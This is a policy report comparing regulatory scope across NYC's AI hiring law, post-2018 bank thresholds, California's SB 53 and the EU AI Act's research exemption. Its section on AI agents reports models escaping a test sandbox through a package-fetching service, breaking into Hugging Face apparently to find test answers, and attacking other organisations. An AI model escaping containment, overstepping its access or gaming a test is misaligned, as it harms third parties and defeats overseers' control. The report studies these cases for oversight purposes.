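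A December 2025 audit by New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli helps distinguish weak enforcement from narrow wording. The auditors examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NYC State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that they called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. Among 32 companies, the auditors found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

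The auditors and the department applied the same law, so narrow wording can't explain that difference. The department could have found more of these cases without any change to the law's scope. But the 17 were only possible violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate how many employers citywide break the law.

The effect of the wording is harder to see because it concerns employers who use hiring software but don't have to have it audited. According to a summary of the Comptroller's findings on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. The wording complicates enforcement because an inspector who sees no audit must first find out whether the employer uses a covered tool. If employers had to register the tools they considered exempt, as providers do under Article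 6(3) of the EU AI Act, inspectors would at least have a list to start from.

To measure the effect of the wording, researchers would have to ask employers what software they use and how much weight they give it. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) might produce some of this information. It requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, including tools that Local Law 144 does not regulate.

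Better enforcement would not necessarily make hiring fairer either, because Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to stop using software that performs badly in an audit. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.75 for women, notify its applicants and keep using the software. The record is therefore good evidence of weak enforcement but contains very little about discrimination.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the $250 billion threshold

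Bank regulators collect much better data than AI regulators, which makes it easier to estimate the effects of a change in scope. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision of US banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised this threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed sorted large banks into four categories based on size and other measures of risk.

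Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and was in the least strict of these categories. It had invested heavily in bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. In March 2023 depositors withdrew about $42 billion in a single day, and the bank failed.

In its review, the Federal Reserve calculated how the bank would have performed under the older rules. One of them, the full liquidity coverage ratio, requires a bank to hold easily sold assets worth at least 100% of the cash it would expect to lose over 30 days of stress.

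| Requirement under the old rules | Estimated result for Silicon Valley Bank |
|---|---|
| Full liquidity coverage ratio | Failed, with about 91% in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023 |
| Stable funding for the coming year | Passed |
| Capital after counting losses on some unsold bonds | Fell from 12.1% to 10.4% of risk-weighted assets, still above the usual 7% minimum with buffer |
| Basic leverage limit for large banks | Passed |
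| Yearly stress tests by the Fed | Would have started in 2020 instead of 2024, with unknown results |

To pass the liquidity test, the bank would have needed about $8 billion more in liquid assets in December and $14 billion more in February. But $14 billion would have covered only a third of the withdrawals on that day in March, so there is strong reason to doubt that the old rules would have saved the bank once the run had started.

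The old rules might still have helped the bank's managers or investors notice the problem sooner, because the bank would have had to publish its liquidity ratio every quarter and run its own stress tests. The Fed concluded that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made it more resilient, according to Fortune (2023).

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objected that the Fed was blaming the 2018 law instead of inflation and its own interest rate increases. The increases clearly contributed, but most banks survived them, and a liquidity rule exists to help banks withstand this kind of pressure. The stronger objection is that the Fed's supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses. The bank was failing an internal liquidity stress test that already applied to it, so part of the problem was supervision rather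 than scope.

The rise from $50 billion to $250 billion also explains less than it seems to. Before the changes, the full liquidity test applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. Silicon Valley Bank passed the foreign exposure threshold in 2020, so it would have had to meet the full test under the old rules even though it never reached $250 billion in assets. The Fed was partly responsible for this gap, because it wrote the 2019 rules and could have applied stricter ones to banks above $100 billion.

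Delays made the gap worse. Even under the looser rules, the bank was due for a supervisory stress test, but a transition period pushed the first one back to 2024, a year after the bank failed. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties creates a similar risk that AI systems will cause harm before the duties apply.

The Fed's calculations assume the bank would have behaved much as it did. It might instead have held more liquid assets, or limited its size and foreign business to avoid the stricter rules. One bank's failure also can't show how many failures a lower threshold would prevent. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, nevertheless concluded that stronger standards should apply to more banks and planned to review the rules for those above $100 billion, according to Sagalow (2023).

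### AI agents that broke out of tests

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with the safety filters that normally stop them turned off. The models ran in a sandbox, a computing environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet, but one service could still fetch software packages from outside. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations during testing.

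OpenAI already met the revenue and compute thresholds for a large frontier developer under California's SB 53, but it had no duty to report this event. According to KQED, the law requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

A California Assembly analysis records that legislators narrowed some categories of critical incident to those that "actually result in harm". That fits a law meant to spare the state trivial reports, but it leaves out near misses. The earlier wording might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face either, because of the exclusion for evaluations.

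OpenAI disclosed the attack itself. Without a reporting duty, nobody outside the companies knows how often similar escapes happen, and legislators would need that information to decide whether the definition is too narrow. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company proposed that developers monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

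Monitoring matters more than reporting in a case like this one. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until days after Hugging Face had stopped it. A duty to report known incidents would not have produced an earlier warning, because OpenAI didn't yet know about the incident. A duty to monitor models during tests might have, if OpenAI had carried it out properly.

### The dispute over the EU's research exemption

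Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. This exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear how the provision applies to a test that a company meant to isolate but that ended up on another organisation's servers.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex (2026) that the law would need updating if the exemption covered such escapes. He argued that the danger arises when the technology becomes available, not when the public can use it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute thought the existing law should apply, because an agent acting in the real world has left the controlled environment that the exemption protects. The two views are compatible, since a legislator can prefer Uuk's interpretation and still want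 clearer wording.

Whether Article 2(8) applies depends partly on which model took part in the attack. OpenAI named both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not released. If Sol was already on the EU market during the test, Article 2(8) should not protect it, because the testing didn't come before its release. OpenAI has a much better case for the unreleased model.

The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would judge each incident separately. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explains how this argument could work. Before staff use a model, a company usually combines it with software, tools and permissions to make a working system. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a general-purpose model as on the market once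 its developer puts such a system into service. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's own use in the EU.

If a developer's European staff are the only users of a coding assistant, their use could still bring the underlying model under the Act before any customer sees it. The argument for coverage is weaker for a hacking test in an American laboratory, because the company may still be testing the model and may not be using it in the EU. Recital 97 also excludes some purely internal processes, but a recital can only help interpret the Act's articles and can't override them.

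Article 2(6) separately exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets this exemption narrowly, partly by comparison with EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. A small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it could qualify, but a commercial model in development probably could not, because the company also intends to sell it. Pistillo acknowledges that size is an imperfect guide, since particle physics experiments can be enormous and still purely scientific.

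The AI Office might avoid some of this dispute by examining the company's risk assessment. Under the code of practice for general-purpose models, developers must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This approach would help most with a model that the company later sells in Europe. It would be harder to apply to a model kept for internal use, even if that model is more dangerous.

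### The Commission's inquiries and California's lawsuit

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies later supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November, according to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

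As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc reports that it was preparing formal investigations, which could begin in December or January. If the Commission opens proceedings, it will have to take a position on the research exemption, and a court may eventually decide whether that position is correct.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to businesses in general, rather than under the reporting duty in SB 53. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored or missed signs of escaping agents in the weeks before the attack. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California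 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

The lawsuit shows that a state can sometimes use general laws where its AI law has a gap. Like the open standards that Kaplow described, general laws can reach conduct that nobody had thought to list. But Bonta is suing after the attack, and the court has not yet ruled. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give full details. A duty to report these events would have entitled the state to at least some of that information without a lawsuit.

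The incidents are good evidence that a category should apply before a model's release, but weaker evidence that a wider category would have prevented the harm. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety policies and strong reasons to avoid public break-ins, yet their precautions failed. Better containment rules might have helped, but another filing requirement might not have.

### What covering too much costs

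A wider category can also do harm by delaying useful products. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that regulators review 50 models before release and each delay costs users $20 million, or $1 billion in total. One of the models would cause $2 billion in damage, and the review has a 50% chance of stopping it, so the expected benefit is also $1 billion. If legislators add 100 harmless models to the category, the cost triples to $3 billion, but the benefit stays the same. The damage from a catastrophe could be large enough to justify many more delays.

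The length of a past delay is easier to measure than the losses it caused. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026, customers lost access for 19 days. A researcher could try to estimate what those customers lost, but to call the restriction over-inclusive, they would also have to show that the models were safe enough to leave on sale. For the licensing bills now before Congress, there are only forecasts of how long approval might take.

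Box-ticking is a more subtle problem. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that Local Law 144 leaves auditors to decide how to access a hiring tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor could therefore meet the formal requirements without learning much about the tool. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) found problems with the required metrics and the data's reliability. They work for an audit firm and built software to help employers comply, so they know the process well but have a commercial interest in more thorough audits. Their findings don't measure how often audits are useless. Better numerical evidence comes from outside AI. Takáts found that money-laundering prosecutions fell as banks filed more reports, though the fall may have had other causes.

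Some companies might shrink or leave a market to avoid the duties. The French study of firms with just under 50 employees used company data to measure this kind of behaviour, although the duties were quite different from those in AI laws. The available figures for the EU's high-risk rules are mostly forecasts, including the first-year compliance costs cited by the appliedAI Institute. A company's warning that it will leave Europe is also a forecast, and making it might help the company win an exemption.

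Better evidence could come after December 2027. The appliedAI Institute has sorted 559 German start-ups by risk class, so researchers could compare how many in each class stop selling in the EU each year before and after the duties begin. Suppose the yearly share that leaves rises from 5% to 13% among high-risk start-ups and from 5% to 7% among low-risk ones. The difference between the two increases, six percentage points, would be a rough estimate of the effect of the high-risk duties, as long as no other change affected only one of the groups.

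Researchers would still have to look at what the departing companies sold. If a provider misreads Article 6(3) and stops selling a safe scheduling tool, customers lose something useful for no benefit. But when a provider withdraws a ranking program because it can't make the program treat applicants fairly, that is part of what the law is meant to achieve.
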